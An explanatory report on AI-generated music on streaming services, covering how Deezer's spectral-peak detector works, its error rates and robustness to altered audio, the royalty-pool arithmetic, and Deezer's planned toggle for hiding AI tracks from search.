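# AI-generated songs on streaming services: YouTube Music's labels and Deezer's exclusion toggle of October 2026

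## What happened in October 2026, and how AI songs reach streaming services

AI-generated songs are recordings that software produces from a short written request. People upload them in large numbers to the same streaming services that carry other music. On 13 October 2026 Deezer, a French streaming service, announced that it would add a switch to let listeners keep these songs out of their search results. *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) gave the company's release date as "before the end of 2026". In mid-November Deezer's chief executive, Alexis Lanternier, told Reuters that the switch would come in December, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Deezer to Launch AI Music Filter as Survey Finds User Demand* (2026).

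On 14 October, YouTube Music announced labels for songs that artists created "primarily" with generative AI. McNeal (2026) reported in *Hate AI songs?* that the labels began to appear the same day. The main YouTube app is due to get them later.

Both measures take effect when a listener comes across a song. By then the song has passed through two or three companies, each of which could have stopped it.

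### From a prompt to a listener

A person can make a song with Suno, a music generator, without playing, singing or composing anything. They type a request, such as one for a slow country song about a closed factory. Suno returns two versions, and the company uses the person's choice between them to learn what people enjoy, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno launches v6 AI music models* (2026).

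At this stage the song exists only inside Suno, where others can listen to it through a link. To release it elsewhere, the person has to download it, and Suno has limited downloads since 3 September 2026. Suno's *An update to our downloads policy and Terms of Service* (2026) sets the limit at 20 songs a month for Pro subscribers and 60 for Premier subscribers. Free users get seven in total, for personal use only, so they may not put a song on a streaming service. Suno says it wants to make it harder for "bad actors to mass-export music". The limits are not very tight, because subscribers can buy extra downloads, and Premier subscribers who work in Suno Studio, the company's production software, have no limit.

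Udio, Suno's best-known rival, disabled downloads after it settled a copyright lawsuit with Universal Music Group in October 2025. Its users can now play their songs only on Udio and can't send them to streaming services. Files that people saved before then may still be in circulation.

The maker of the country song then sends the file to a distributor, a company such as DistroKid or TuneCore that delivers recordings from artists and record labels to streaming services. The maker also supplies a title, an artist name, cover art and, if the distributor asks for it, a statement that AI was involved.

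A distributor can also refuse AI-generated tracks. On 30 April 2026, Believe, the French company that owns TuneCore, began automatically blocking tracks from generators it regarded as unlicensed, including Suno, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno inks global licensing deal with Believe* (2026). Its chief executive, Denis Ladegaillerie, told Music Business Worldwide that he did not understand why streaming services were not blocking these tracks too. In his view, they create copyright liability, spoil the service for users and mostly serve fraud. In September, Believe signed its own licensing deal with Suno and agreed to distribute songs from Suno's new models, according to Music Week's *Suno rolls out new generation of AI music models* (2026). Believe's test was therefore whether the generator was licensed, rather than whether the music was AI-generated. Other distributors are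 not bound by Believe's decision to refuse a track.

The streaming service can first act when the distributor delivers the file. It can analyse the audio, read any statement about AI that came with it, and then reject the song or add it to the catalogue with a tag. Listeners can then find the song through search, the service's algorithmic recommendations, or playlists made by its editors or other users.

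The Velvet Sundown, a supposed four-man rock band that turned out to be an AI project, shows how well this can work. In 2025 its songs appeared in Discover Weekly, the playlist that Spotify's algorithm makes for each user, and on third-party playlists with hundreds of thousands of followers. Michigan Public (2025) reported that the songs had millions of streams within a few weeks. If Spotify had kept them out of its own recommendations, listeners might still have found them through the third-party playlists.

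Of more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer in October 2026, nearly 57% already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists, according to company data in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026). Because one track is enough to be counted, the figure shows how widely these songs have spread but is a poor guide to how often people play them.

A service can still step in at two points. It can show the listener a notice on screen while the song plays, and it can act when it pays royalties some weeks or months later.

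### Fully AI-generated and AI-assisted music

A fully AI-generated track is a recording whose music and vocals all come from a generative model, usually from a text prompt. Deezer also calls these tracks "100% AI-generated". An AI-assisted track is made by people who used AI for part of the work, such as the lyrics, one instrument or the mixing.

The country song about the factory is fully AI-generated. A singer who records her own song with her band and then uses an AI tool to balance the volume of the instruments has made an AI-assisted track. Few people would dispute either classification.

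If a band writes a song and plays all the instruments but has a model sing the lead vocal, the recording is AI-assisted by the definitions above, because people made a good part of it. Under the music industry's own guidelines, it would be AI-generated. In July 2026 IFPI, which represents record companies worldwide, and several other organisations proposed two voluntary labels, "AI-Generated" and "AI-Assisted". The first is for recordings in which AI produced all or "the primary portion" of the creative elements, and IFPI's *Music Community Introduces New Labeling Program to Distinguish Generative AI* (2026) lists an AI lead vocal as sufficient by itself. To count as "AI-Assisted", a recording needs humans on the lead vocal and the primary instruments. YouTube's word "primarily" doesn't settle how the band's song should be labelled. McNeal's example is easier to classify because both the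 composition and the vocals come from a model.

Agreeing on a threshold could fix this. A harder problem is that the sound of a recording does not reveal who wrote the song. Suno's current models can start from a voice memo or change a single line of a finished song. A songwriter who hums her own melody into a phone and lets Suno perform it has done real creative work, yet every sound on the finished recording may be synthetic. A human band can also record words and a tune that a model wrote, and listeners would have no way to tell. For now, the IFPI labels do not cover AI in lyrics or composition.

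Lanternier told Reuters that tracks made with some AI assistance are still harder to detect, and Deezer's switch will not apply to them.

### The royalty pool

Subscribers to a streaming service pay a monthly fee, and the service does not pass on a fixed price for each play. It sets aside part of its income for rights holders, which is the royalty pool, and usually divides this money by share of streams:

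payout = pool × (track's streams ÷ all streams)

If the pool for a month is €1 million and listeners play 100 million streams, each stream is worth one cent, and a song with a million streams earns €10,000. If AI-generated songs then add another 2 million streams, the total rises to 102 million, but the pool stays at €1 million because subscribers pay the same fee however much they listen. The song with a million streams now earns about €9,804, a loss of €196, even though its audience has not shrunk. Across all the older songs, the loss comes to about €19,600, which goes to the uploaders of the new songs.

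The formula counts a stream the same way whether or not a person was listening. If the 2 million extra streams come from bots (software that plays tracks to collect royalties), the other artists lose the same amount, and the money goes to someone whose music nobody chose to hear. Services therefore try to find these plays and leave them out of the count. Some real listeners will play AI songs in place of other music. When they do, the total does not grow, and the artist they would otherwise have played loses the full cent for each play.

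A track without any streams therefore takes no money from other artists, however many such tracks there are. The upload statistics, which tend to be alarming, don't show how much money AI music receives. Apple Music executive Oliver Schusser said in April 2026 that more than a third of the tracks that arrive each month are fully AI-generated, but that AI music makes up less than 0.5% of listening, according to MacRumors' *Apple Music to Label AI-Generated Songs* (2026). If Apple divided its pool strictly by the formula, less than 0.5% of the money would go to AI music.

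A new song made by a human dilutes the pool in the same way, but one person can make thousands of AI songs at very little cost, so even tiny earnings per track may be worth collecting. Real contracts are more complicated than the formula. Some services give certain streams more weight or pay only for tracks that reach a minimum number of plays, and extra listening on free tiers can bring in extra advertising money. In each case, the rights holders still share one sum, so a larger share for one means a smaller share for the rest.

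### What a service can do about AI songs

Services have five measures to choose from, and most of them combine several.

- A label, or tag, is a notice to listeners that a track, album or artist involves AI. It does not hide or demote anything by itself.
- A filter, or toggle, is a setting with which a listener hides labelled music from his or her own use of the service. Nothing changes for other listeners.
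- Exclusion from recommendations is a decision by the service that applies to everyone. The track stays in the catalogue and people can still search for it, but the algorithm does not suggest it and editors leave it off their playlists.
- Demonetisation means that the track stays available but earns no royalties, or none from a particular source of income. Tidal has pledged to do this with AI-generated tracks, according to Free Press Journal's *YouTube Music Begins Labelling AI-Generated Songs* (2026).
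- A ban keeps the music out of the catalogue altogether. Bandcamp, where fans buy music directly from artists, has banned music that is fully or substantially AI-generated, as Pulse Nigeria notes.

Labels and filters let listeners decide what to hear. The other measures take away at least part of that choice or target the uploader's income. The measures also address different complaints. A label may be enough for someone who feels deceived by a synthetic singer, but it does nothing for a songwriter whose share of the royalty pool is shrinking. Excluding AI songs from recommendations helps the songwriter indirectly, because a track that the service never suggests will probably get fewer streams. Deezer gives this as a reason for its own exclusions and describes them as a first step towards protecting the pool.

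To do any of this, a service has to know which tracks are AI-generated. It can find out through detection, which means analysing the sound, or through disclosure, where the artist, record label or distributor states that AI was used when sending the track.

Detection software can identify AI-generated songs even when uploaders don't disclose them, but it can make mistakes. The most serious is the false positive, where it identifies a human-made track as AI-generated. A wrong label is embarrassing, but the service can remove it. A mistaken ban or demonetisation does more harm, because the musician loses income until someone corrects the error. A detector may therefore be accurate enough for labelling songs but not for withholding money.

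Disclosure suits AI-assisted music better because it can describe things that are hard or impossible to hear, such as AI lyrics or a single synthetic instrument. But it depends on honesty, and the more uploaders stand to lose by admitting they used AI, the less reason they have to admit it. People who upload songs in bulk for fraudulent plays have no reason to disclose it. Music Business Worldwide's *5 things to know about Suno’s BMG licensing deal* (2026) reports that Spotify, which bases its AI credits on such disclosures, concedes that a track without a credit may still contain AI.

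YouTube uses both methods, combining its own tools with information from its music partners. The companies that make the generators could also help. Suno said in August 2026 that it would adopt watermarks, which are signals hidden in the audio, so that other companies can recognise its songs. Suno says the watermarks are designed to resist tampering, but that doesn't guarantee they will. A service that could read them would not need to trust the uploader or judge from the music alone. It would still need another method for songs from generators that add no watermark and for songs whose watermark had been removed.

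## How Deezer detects AI-generated songs

Deezer detects AI-generated songs by analysing their sound. In TechRadar's *What we're really fighting is people scripting computers*, Manuel Moussallam, the company's head of research, said his team started work on the detector in 2022 and put a first version into use in September 2023. He expected that Deezer might one day have to take down every song from generators trained on unlicensed music, and would then need a way to find them.

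Deezer first showed listeners the results in June 2025, when it began to tag albums that include fully AI-generated tracks. Jaime.Deezer (2025), a community manager at the company, explained in *Deezer Just Rolled Out the World's First AI Music Tagging System* that Deezer also keeps these tracks out of its algorithmic recommendations and editorial playlists. Five months later, a user replied that the tag appeared on an album's page but not beside the song, which doesn't help someone listening to a playlist.

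### Why generators leave peaks in the sound

A digital recording often consists of 44,100 or 48,000 numbers per second. In most music generators, one part of the model composes a compressed version of the song with far fewer values per second, and another part, the decoder, expands it into audio. Encodec, an open-source decoder that several generators use, expands each step of the compressed version into 320 numbers, so one second of audio at 48,000 numbers per second takes 150 steps.

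The expansion, or upsampling, happens in several layers and leaves a trace. Afchar, Meseguer-Brocal and colleagues (2025), who include researchers at Deezer, explained why in *A Fourier Explanation of AI-music Artifacts*. For example, a layer that receives 1,000 values per second and has to produce 8,000 inserts seven zeros after each value, then runs a short filter over the result to fill the gaps.

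The trace appears in the spectrum, a graph of how much energy a sound has at each frequency. Inserting zeros keeps the original spectrum but adds copies of it higher up, one every 1,000 Hz. The original has a tall peak at 0 Hz because the values inside the network do not average out to zero, and each copy has the same peak. In general, a layer that receives f values per second and multiplies their number by k produces peaks at

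0, f, 2f, 3f, … up to kf ÷ 2

In the example, that means five peaks, at 0, 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 Hz.

The filter is usually too short to remove the narrow peaks. It may consist of only three, five or seven numbers, so it can raise or lower broad regions of the spectrum but can't cut out a row of them. The next layer then copies the pattern, including the peaks. Encodec's four layers multiply the number of values by 8, 5, 4 and 2, or 320 in all, and leave 161 peaks, one every 150 Hz from 0 to 24,000 Hz.

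To find out whether training affects the pattern, the team trained another open-source decoder, DAC, four times. Two runs used the same music collection with different random starting values, and the others used two different collections. The peaks differed slightly in height but appeared at the same frequencies every time. A company that retrained its generator on licensed music would therefore probably leave peaks at the same frequencies, but redesigning the decoder would move them.

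The mathematical argument covers only fairly simple decoders. Suno and Udio keep their designs secret, so outsiders cannot check which peaks the theory predicts for them. For these two services, the evidence is the tell-tale patterns found in their songs, which are clear for Suno and fuzzier for Udio.

### How the classifier uses the peaks

At any moment in a song, the notes are much stronger than these small peaks, but the notes change while the peaks stay at the same frequencies. Afchar and colleagues therefore average the spectrum over the whole track, which smooths out the melody. They subtract the background so that only narrow peaks remain, and they keep roughly the range from 5,000 to 16,000 Hz, where there is less melody. The result is a list of numbers, x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, giving the height of any peak in each narrow frequency band.

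A logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds of classifier, turns the list into a score between 0 and 1:

score = σ(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + …)

The weights w come from training on tracks whose origin the researchers know. A frequency where AI-generated tracks tend to have a peak gets a positive weight. The constant b shifts all scores up or down, and the function σ maps the sum to the range from 0 to 1. A track with peaks at the positively weighted frequencies scores close to 1.

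This classifier has about 10,000 weights, compared with about 20 million in SpecTTTra, a rival detector. It was still almost perfect on generators it had trained on, recognising every test song from Suno v3.5 and one version of Udio, and it classed 99.97% of human recordings as human. Moussallam told TechRadar that his team had first tried more complicated methods, then realised it did not need "a big AI".

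High scores in such tests can be misleading. If the human recordings in a training set are mostly classical and the AI-generated ones mostly pop, a detector may just learn to recognise classical music. Afchar, Meseguer-Brocal and Hennequin (2025) avoided this problem in an earlier paper, *AI-Generated Music Detection and its Challenges*. They compressed 25,000 human recordings in 16 genres and rebuilt each one with nine different decoder settings. The 225,000 copies had the same music and bitrate as the originals, so a detector could distinguish them from the originals only by the decoder's traces.

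A small neural network could tell originals from copies with 99.8% accuracy, using snippets less than a second long. The researchers also tested it on 50 pieces that Meta's generator MusicGen had made from text prompts, and it correctly classified 99.9% of the snippets. MusicGen uses Encodec's decoder, whose output the network had already been trained to detect.

### Altered audio and unfamiliar generators

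Afchar, Meseguer-Brocal and Hennequin doubted that their network's 99.8% accuracy would hold in real use. People often alter songs before uploading them, sometimes innocently and sometimes to avoid detection, so the researchers altered the test recordings in ways that were absent from the network's training data.

The detector recognised only 1% to 3% of the tracks from Encodec and DAC after their pitch was changed, but it still caught nearly all of those from the other decoders. On average, it found about a third of the synthetic tracks after noise was added, and 17% to 49% after the files were re-encoded at low quality, depending on the format. Equalisation and reverb made little difference.

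The network did much better on human recordings, classing more than 99% of them as human whatever the alteration. The researchers infer that it recognises the traces of particular decoders and treats everything else as human by default. Alterations therefore help AI-generated songs evade detection, but they don't seem to make the network mistake human recordings for AI-generated ones. Further training on the altered tracks restored the high scores, but the researchers expect new alterations to keep appearing and compare maintaining a detector to maintaining antivirus software.

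The peaks explain why pitch is such a problem. Raising the pitch or speed of a recording multiplies all its frequencies by the same factor, so the peaks no longer fall where the classifier has its weights. Dugelay, Barand and colleagues (2026), two of whom work at Deezer, dealt with speed changes in *Improved Robustness in AI-Generated Music Detection*. They put the frequencies on a logarithmic scale, where multiplying by a factor a becomes a simple shift:

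log(a × f) = log a + log f

The pattern of peaks then moves along the scale without changing its shape. Their detector slides a template of the pattern along the scale and scores the best match. The position of that match also shows how much someone has sped the song up or slowed it down.

The new detector scored an F1 of 0.986 on Suno v5 songs at random speeds. F1 combines the share of AI songs found with the share of flags that were right, and a perfect score is 1. The earlier Fourier method scored 0.675, even after training on sped-up and slowed-down songs.

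Pitch shifting that keeps the song's length is harder for the detector, because it also stretches the sound in time. F1 fell to 0.279. Nearly 99% of the detector's flags were still right, so the low F1 means that it found only about one AI song in six. Its scores separated AI songs from other songs quite well, so a lower threshold might recover many of the missed songs.

Other detectors have similar weaknesses. Cros Vila, Sturm and colleagues (2025) studied 30,000 full tracks, 20,000 of them AI-generated, in *The AI music arms race*. According to a summary by Dugelay and colleagues, every detector evaluated in the study, including a commercial one, failed on many AI songs after simple changes to the audio.

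A detector can miss unaltered songs if their generator was absent from its training data. When Afchar, Meseguer-Brocal and Hennequin trained their network on a single decoder, it also recognised other settings of that decoder, but its success rate on unrelated decoders was almost always near zero. The later Fourier method was perfect on the version of Udio it was trained on but detected only 39.83% of songs from another version. Afchar and colleagues suspect that Udio changed its model's architecture between the two versions.

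Liu, Meerza and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest independent test, using *MUSEBENCH*, a collection of 361,166 tracks. They retrained Deezer's Fourier method ten times, each time leaving out a different generator and then testing the method on that generator's tracks. It missed 0.3% of tracks from Mustango and 1.7% from Suno, but 61.3% from Udio, 92.7% from Stable Audio Open and 97.3% from Google DeepMind's Lyria RealTime.

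Liu and colleagues suggest that a detector trained on one generator works better on another when the two generators' training music overlaps. For the Fourier method, a shared decoder design seems a better explanation, since DAC's peaks stayed in the same place whatever music it was trained on. MusicGen and MAGNeT, for example, both use Encodec, and the method did well on each when trained on the other. Liu and colleagues took their Suno songs from versions 2 to 3.5, so the low figure for Suno may not hold for its current models.

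### The detector that Deezer uses

These results can't be applied directly to Deezer's own service. Afchar, Meseguer Brocal and colleagues state in *AI-Music Detection*, the notes to their published code, that the Fourier method is one component of the production detector. Deezer has added several unpublished layers and keeps updating the tool. It also says that the neural network from the first paper is not the tool it uses.

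The company claims the production detector is much better with unfamiliar generators. According to Wendel, it recognises songs from Suno, Udio and Riffusion, and Deezer can add almost any similar generator if it has examples. Deezer also says it has made "significant progress" towards detecting AI-generated music without examples from the generator that made it.

Dugelay and colleagues write that their detector, the earlier Fourier method and other leading published systems do not generalise to new generators and need retraining. Deezer's unpublished layers may do better, but the company has not quantified its progress. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the detector catches most songs from an unknown generator or only a few more than before.

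In December 2024, Deezer applied for two patents on methods of finding signatures that distinguish synthetic from authentic audio. The European and US patent offices published the applications in June 2026. The filings may protect Deezer's methods from competitors, but their publication is not evidence that the methods work well.

Deezer has a commercial interest in its detector's reputation for accuracy. Since January 2026 it has licensed the detector to streaming services, distributors and rights organisations, and it has completed tests with Sacem, the French society that collects royalties for songwriters, according to Deezer (2026). In June it launched a free website where people can check their playlists on 20 streaming services for AI-generated songs.

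Deezer receives well over 100,000 tracks a day, so its detector has to use little computing time per track. The Fourier method was the fastest of the nine detectors that Liu and colleagues timed, taking 0.063 milliseconds per track on a single graphics processor, while the slowest took 4.25 milliseconds. A large service could screen every track with a fast method like this and reserve slower ones for doubtful cases.

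### How often Deezer might tag a human song

Deezer advertises an accuracy of 99.8%, which it explains as the share of AI-generated tracks it catches, so it may miss two in 1,000. Accuracy usually also accounts for human-made tracks wrongly flagged as AI-generated. Lanternier, Deezer's chief executive, appeared on French radio in July 2026, and RTL's *90.000 chansons générées par IA chaque jour* (2026) gives the company's claim as 99.9%. At nearly 90,000 AI-generated tracks a day, a 0.2% miss rate means about 180 missed tracks. Deezer can measure this rate only on songs it knows to be AI-generated, so if its detector misses every song from a new generator, those songs are counted in neither the miss rate nor the daily total.

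Musicians have more reason to care about false positives. Suppose that Deezer receives 90,000 human-made tracks a day and wrongly tags 0.1% of them:

90,000 × 0.001 = 90 wrong tags a day, or about 33,000 a year

Deezer claims to do at least ten times better. Its licensing page, *Detect AI music*, gives a false-positive rate "below 0.01%", or fewer than one human track in 10,000. At that rate, Deezer would wrongly tag at most nine human tracks a day, or about 3,300 a year.

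Deezer does not say on that page how it measured the rate, and confirming such a low rate takes a lot of music. If a detector makes no mistakes on n human tracks, its true error rate is below about 3 ÷ n, with 95% confidence. To support a claim of 0.01%, Deezer would need to test about 30,000 human tracks without a mistake, and it certainly has enough music to do so.

The published Fourier method makes many more mistakes. Liu and colleagues found false-positive rates of 2.0% on 10-second clips and 0.66% on 30-second clips. A rate of 0.66% would produce nearly 600 wrong tags a day.

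They also tested the detector on 8,672 human recordings from before 2010, from a collection it had not been trained on, and it wrongly flagged 5.6% of them as AI-generated. That was the best result among the nine detectors in that test. One neural network that had been almost perfect in the main test flagged 72% of these older recordings. Because a detector's performance can vary this much between collections of human music, buyers would do well to test any detector on their own catalogue.

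Detectors may also misclassify human songs that people have sped up or otherwise edited before uploading. *Distinguishing AI-Generated Music from Edited Audio as a Hard-Negative Robustness Task* (2026) counts edited songs as human and tests whether a detector can separate them from AI-generated versions of related songs.

The same error rate can also matter more to some of Deezer's customers than to Deezer. If a distributor handled 10,000 new tracks and only 100 were AI-generated, a detector that matched the Fourier method's results on 30-second clips would correctly flag about 99 AI-generated tracks and wrongly flag about 65 human ones, so about two in five flags would be wrong. At Deezer's claimed error rate of 0.01%, only about one flag in 100 would be wrong.

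A song wrongly tagged as AI-generated stays on Deezer and can still earn royalties, but it disappears from recommendations and editorial playlists. For a little-known artist, that may do more harm than the embarrassment of the label. Dugelay and colleagues warn that false positives can do "irreparable financial and reputational harm", and they want people to review a detector's scores before a company acts on them. Deezer says it excludes tagged songs from recommendations automatically.

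The artist's options are limited. Deezer has a general "Report a problem" button for incorrect information on an album or track, introduced mainly so fans could report music on the wrong artist's page. Its June 2026 announcement answers common questions about the detector but does not mention an appeal. The artist would probably have to contact Deezer or the distributor and offer evidence such as the separate recordings of each instrument. A detector based on peaks makes a tag easier to review because staff can see which peaks in the spectrum led to it. This is much harder with a large neural network.

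### AI-assisted songs

The peaks show only that a decoder produced the sound. In the first Deezer experiment, all the "synthetic" training tracks were human performances that the researchers had passed through a decoder, and the network flagged them, as it was meant to.

Deezer calls the tracks it tags "100% AI-generated", but Moussallam told TechRadar, "Right now, we can't really say that we only detect fully AI-generated songs." The detector measures how strong the markers of AI generation are, and Deezer tags an album when they are strong enough. This measurement doesn't show whether the artist wrote the lyrics or added a few human parts.

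Some songwriters have complained about this in the replies to Jaime.Deezer. One said they had written and copyrighted a song years earlier and paid singers whose versions were disappointing. The songwriter then gave an AI service the music and a recording of their own singing, asked for a cover version, edited the result and added a vocal harmony. The songwriter said the song took five days and Deezer tagged it as AI-generated.

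The detector was probably right about most of the sound on that recording, but the tag wrongly described how the song came about. The songwriter proposed that Deezer ask artists to disclose what they had contributed.

A recording can also mix synthetic and human sound. If a band plays its own instruments behind an AI-generated singer, the instruments may partly cover the singer's peaks. The score then depends partly on how loud the voice is. Afchar, Meseguer-Brocal and Hennequin caution against reading a detector's score as a percentage of AI content. A score of 0.6 does not mean that AI made 60% of the song.

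Moussallam's team is now trying to detect AI separately in each stem, or individual part, of a recording, such as the vocals or the drums. Deezer could then say, for example, that the voice is synthetic and the guitar is not. Moussallam said this research was not ready to share.

Liu and colleagues included 9,887 "co-created" tracks in their collection, made by having a version of MusicGen remix human-composed recordings, following suggestions from 31 professional musicians. Deezer's Fourier method misclassified 36.8% of these as human, and Ircam Amplify, a commercial detector, misclassified 39.6% of a smaller sample. One of the neural networks flagged all of them, but it also flagged 72% of the older human recordings. MusicGen produced the final audio of every remix, so the test covers human compositions rendered in synthetic audio but not human recordings with one AI-generated part.

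Reliably detecting AI-generated music in television broadcasts remains an unsolved problem. *Assessing AI-generated music detection in real-world broadcast monitoring* (2026) describes *AI-OpenBMAT*, a test collection that combines human-made music with matching continuations by Suno, at the lengths and volumes typical of television sound.

In *AI-Generated Song Detection via Lyrics Transcripts*, Frohmann, Epure and colleagues (2025) used speech recognition to transcribe songs' lyrics, then classified the text. Their method was more robust than audio-based ones when the sound had been altered or the generator was different, presumably because the words survive such changes. It might detect AI-written lyrics sung by a human band, which a search for peaks would miss, but it might miss a songwriter who used AI only for the sound. Using both methods would help show which parts of a song involved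 AI, though neither would reveal who wrote the tune.

### Deezer's counts of AI-generated uploads

Since early 2025, Deezer has published the number of AI-generated tracks it receives. The early figures in the table below come from its June 2025 announcement and from Deezer (2025), a November 2025 release. SoundGuys reported the share for January 2025. PPC Land (2026) gives the share for September 2025, and Briefly's *Deezer opens its AI music detection tool to other platforms* gives the daily number for that month and the figures for January 2026. The last two rows are from Deezer's releases in June and October 2026. The right-hand column is calculated from the other two.

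| Month | Fully AI-generated tracks a day | Share of all deliveries | Other tracks a day (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | – | 10% | – |
| June 2025 | over 20,000 | about 18% | 91,000 |
| September 2025 | 30,000 | 28% | 77,000 |
| November 2025 | over 50,000 | over 34% | 97,000 |
| January 2026 | over 60,000 | 39% | 94,000 |
| June 2026 | nearly 75,000 | over 44% | 95,000 |
| October 2026 | nearly 90,000 | over 50% on peak days | 90,000 |

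In July 2026, AI-generated songs first made up more than half of the tracks submitted to Deezer each day, as Belfiore (2026) reported in *Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour sont générés*.

All these counts come from Deezer's own detector. If Deezer trains the detector to recognise another generator, the count goes up even if people upload no more AI-generated songs than before. That probably explains little of the increase, though. Total deliveries, which Deezer can count without a detector, rose from about 111,000 a day in June 2025 to about 180,000 in October 2026, while the number of other tracks hardly changed. At least among uploads, AI-generated songs seem to have added to human music without yet replacing much of it.

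Deezer's running total is higher than its daily figures imply. Deezer reported 13.4 million AI-generated tracks for 2025, and Wendel gives more than 42 million from January 2025 to August 2026. That leaves 28.6 million for the first eight months of 2026, or nearly 118,000 a day, well above the 60,000 to 90,000 that Deezer reported receiving. The total may also include older AI-generated tracks that Deezer found already in its catalogue. Deezer had tagged more than 14 million albums by October.

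Apple's figure for April 2026 is the nearest thing to an independent check on Deezer's. It puts fully AI-generated songs at more than a third of monthly deliveries, somewhat below the 44% that TechRadar gives for Deezer in the same month. The two services may receive different music, and Apple may count differently, but both figures are a very large share of new uploads.

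## Deezer's toggle for excluding AI-generated music

Deezer's new switch will let listeners remove fully AI-generated tracks, albums and "the related artists" from their search results. Wendel announced it on 13 October 2026 for release worldwide before the end of the year. Listeners can turn the switch off to see the music in their searches again.

Search results are the only part of the service that Deezer has said the switch will change, although the announcement's headline promised that people could "fully exclude" AI-generated music from their streaming experience.

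### The launch date

Some reports gave the impression that listeners could already use the switch. In the summary of *Deezer va permettre à ses utilisateurs d'exclure la musique générée par IA* (2026), L'Internaute wrote that people could now exclude AI music from their searches and playlists, although the headline was in the future tense. The headline of McKerrell's *Deezer will now let users fully exclude AI-generated music* (2026), published by What Hi-Fi on 22 October, could easily give readers the same impression.

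The confusion predates the announcement. In spring 2026, Wieduwilt (2026) wrote in *BBC asks why Spotify still has no AI music filter* that Deezer's listeners could already switch AI tracks off. At that time, Deezer labelled these tracks and kept them out of recommendations, but had no such setting. Wieduwilt may have mistaken the automatic exclusion for one.

Nehrkorn (2026), in *Deezer lässt KI-Musik per Schalter verstummen*, reported the timetable correctly on the day of the announcement. The toggle was not yet available in mid-November, when Lanternier told Reuters to expect it in December, and its release had not been announced by 5 December.

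### A search with the switch off and on

Because Deezer already leaves detected tracks out of everyone's recommendations and editorial playlists, the switch matters mainly for search, where these tracks still appear.

A listener who searches Deezer for The Velvet Sundown, the AI band that became popular on Spotify, finds the band's page, albums and songs if the toggle is off. If she opens an album, it has the label "AI-generated content", which a member of Deezer's forum noticed on one of the band's releases in June 2025. If the toggle is on, the search results leave out the band, its albums and its songs.

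The toggle will probably be more useful when a listener doesn't have a particular artist in mind. If she searches for slow blues, human and AI-generated songs can appear side by side. In late 2025, Deezer showed its AI label on album pages but not beside songs, so she would have had to open each album to tell them apart.

According to the replies to Jaime.Deezer, one forum member took 30 songs that Spotify had recommended, looked up each song's album on Deezer, and found the AI label on at least four. Other songs "looked suspicious" but had no label. The toggle would save a listener the work of finding the labeled songs, but it would leave the unlabeled ones in the results, including any AI-generated songs that Deezer's detector missed.

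### Playlists, links and mixed catalogues

Many listeners, including more than half of the people who joined Deezer in October, have already saved AI-generated songs. If the switch affects only search, those songs will stay in their playlists and keep playing. L'Internaute mentions playlists, which goes beyond what Deezer announced. Until Deezer explains this, listeners can look for these songs with its free playlist scanner and delete them by hand.

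A shared link raises the same problem, because it opens a song without a search. To block the song, Deezer would have to refuse to play it or at least show a warning first. Some users want this. In August 2025, one asked in the forum for a setting that would stop AI music from ever playing on their account, which goes much further than what Deezer has described.

The phrase "related artists" could cause more trouble, because Deezer has not published a threshold for how much of an artist's catalogue must be AI-generated before the switch hides the artist. If one AI-generated album is enough, a singer with five albums of her own and a sixth made with Suno would have all six hidden. Her first five would stay visible if Deezer hides only artists whose whole catalogue is AI-generated.

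Albums, too, can mix AI and human recordings. When Deezer introduced its label, The Independent's *Music streaming service Deezer adds AI song tags in fight against fraud* (2025) described it as a notice that some of an album's tracks involved AI. Hiding a labelled album could therefore hide human recordings as well.

Deezer says it labels albums rather than tracks to reduce errors, according to Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026). Whether this works depends on how many flagged tracks it takes to label an album. At Deezer's claimed error rate of one human track in 10,000, the chance of wrongly labelling a human album with ten tracks would be about

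one flag is enough: 10 × 1/10,000 = 1 in 1,000

two flags are needed: 45 × (1/10,000)² ≈ 1 in 2.2 million

The 45 is the number of possible pairs among ten tracks. The calculation assumes that errors on different tracks are independent, which is too optimistic, since songs from the same sessions may confuse the detector in the same way. Requiring a second flag before labelling an album would still help a lot, because otherwise one mistaken flag would put the label on all ten songs. This safeguard can't protect a single, which has only one track.

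In November 2025 a forum member reported that Deezer had labelled an album by Enlly Blue but left one of the artist's singles unlabelled. Hiding related artists would also exclude unlabelled singles like this one, which may be why Deezer included those artists in the toggle.

AI-assisted songs are supposed to stay visible, but the detector can't always tell them from fully AI-generated ones, so some will probably disappear from search too.

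Deezer has not stated the default setting either. Its announcement describes listeners "activating" the switch to hide AI music, which suggests that it will be off at first. The default matters because many people never change their settings.

The switch also makes a wrong label more harmful. At present, a fan can find a wrongly labelled song by searching for the musician's name. With the switch on, the song will not appear in the search results, and the fan may conclude that the musician has left Deezer.

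The October announcement does not explain how a musician could contest this. Spotify, by comparison, notifies anyone it believes is an "AI Persona" (its term for an AI creator posing as a human artist) and lets them appeal, according to Michigan Public's *Spotify will now label AI creators posing as human artists* (2026).

Some distributors handle appeals themselves. Ditto Music's *My release was flagged as AI-generated. How do I prove it isn't?* asks musicians for links, screenshots and screen recordings. Suitable evidence includes a long social media history, concert footage, press coverage and proof of how they produced the music. New artists who record at home may have no concert footage or press coverage, and they most need people to find their songs.

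### Deezer's reasons and its business

Lanternier gives user demand as the main reason for the switch. He says everyone will have the option to "focus only on human creators and creations, if they wish." The announcement also cites Deezer's 2025 survey, in which 45% of streaming users wanted such a filter. In 2025, several users on Deezer's forum also asked for an account-wide setting.

Moussallam, the head of research, told TechRadar that he objects to people who write scripts to generate thousands of songs and upload them in batches. He has no objection to people using AI to make music for other people, and he expects them to do great things with it. He also wanted to avoid recommending AI music to listeners who don't know what it is, which he called "an awful feeling".

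The switch fits the second concern better than the first. It sorts songs by their sound, so it hides an AI-generated song that someone spent a week on as well as songs produced by a script. To target bulk uploads, Deezer would have to look at how many songs an account delivers and how quickly.

Deezer also has a financial interest. It sells its detector to other companies, and the October announcement includes a link for potential buyers. Billboard uses the detector to find AI-generated tracks in its charts. A popular switch would advertise the detector and give Deezer a feature that larger rivals lack.

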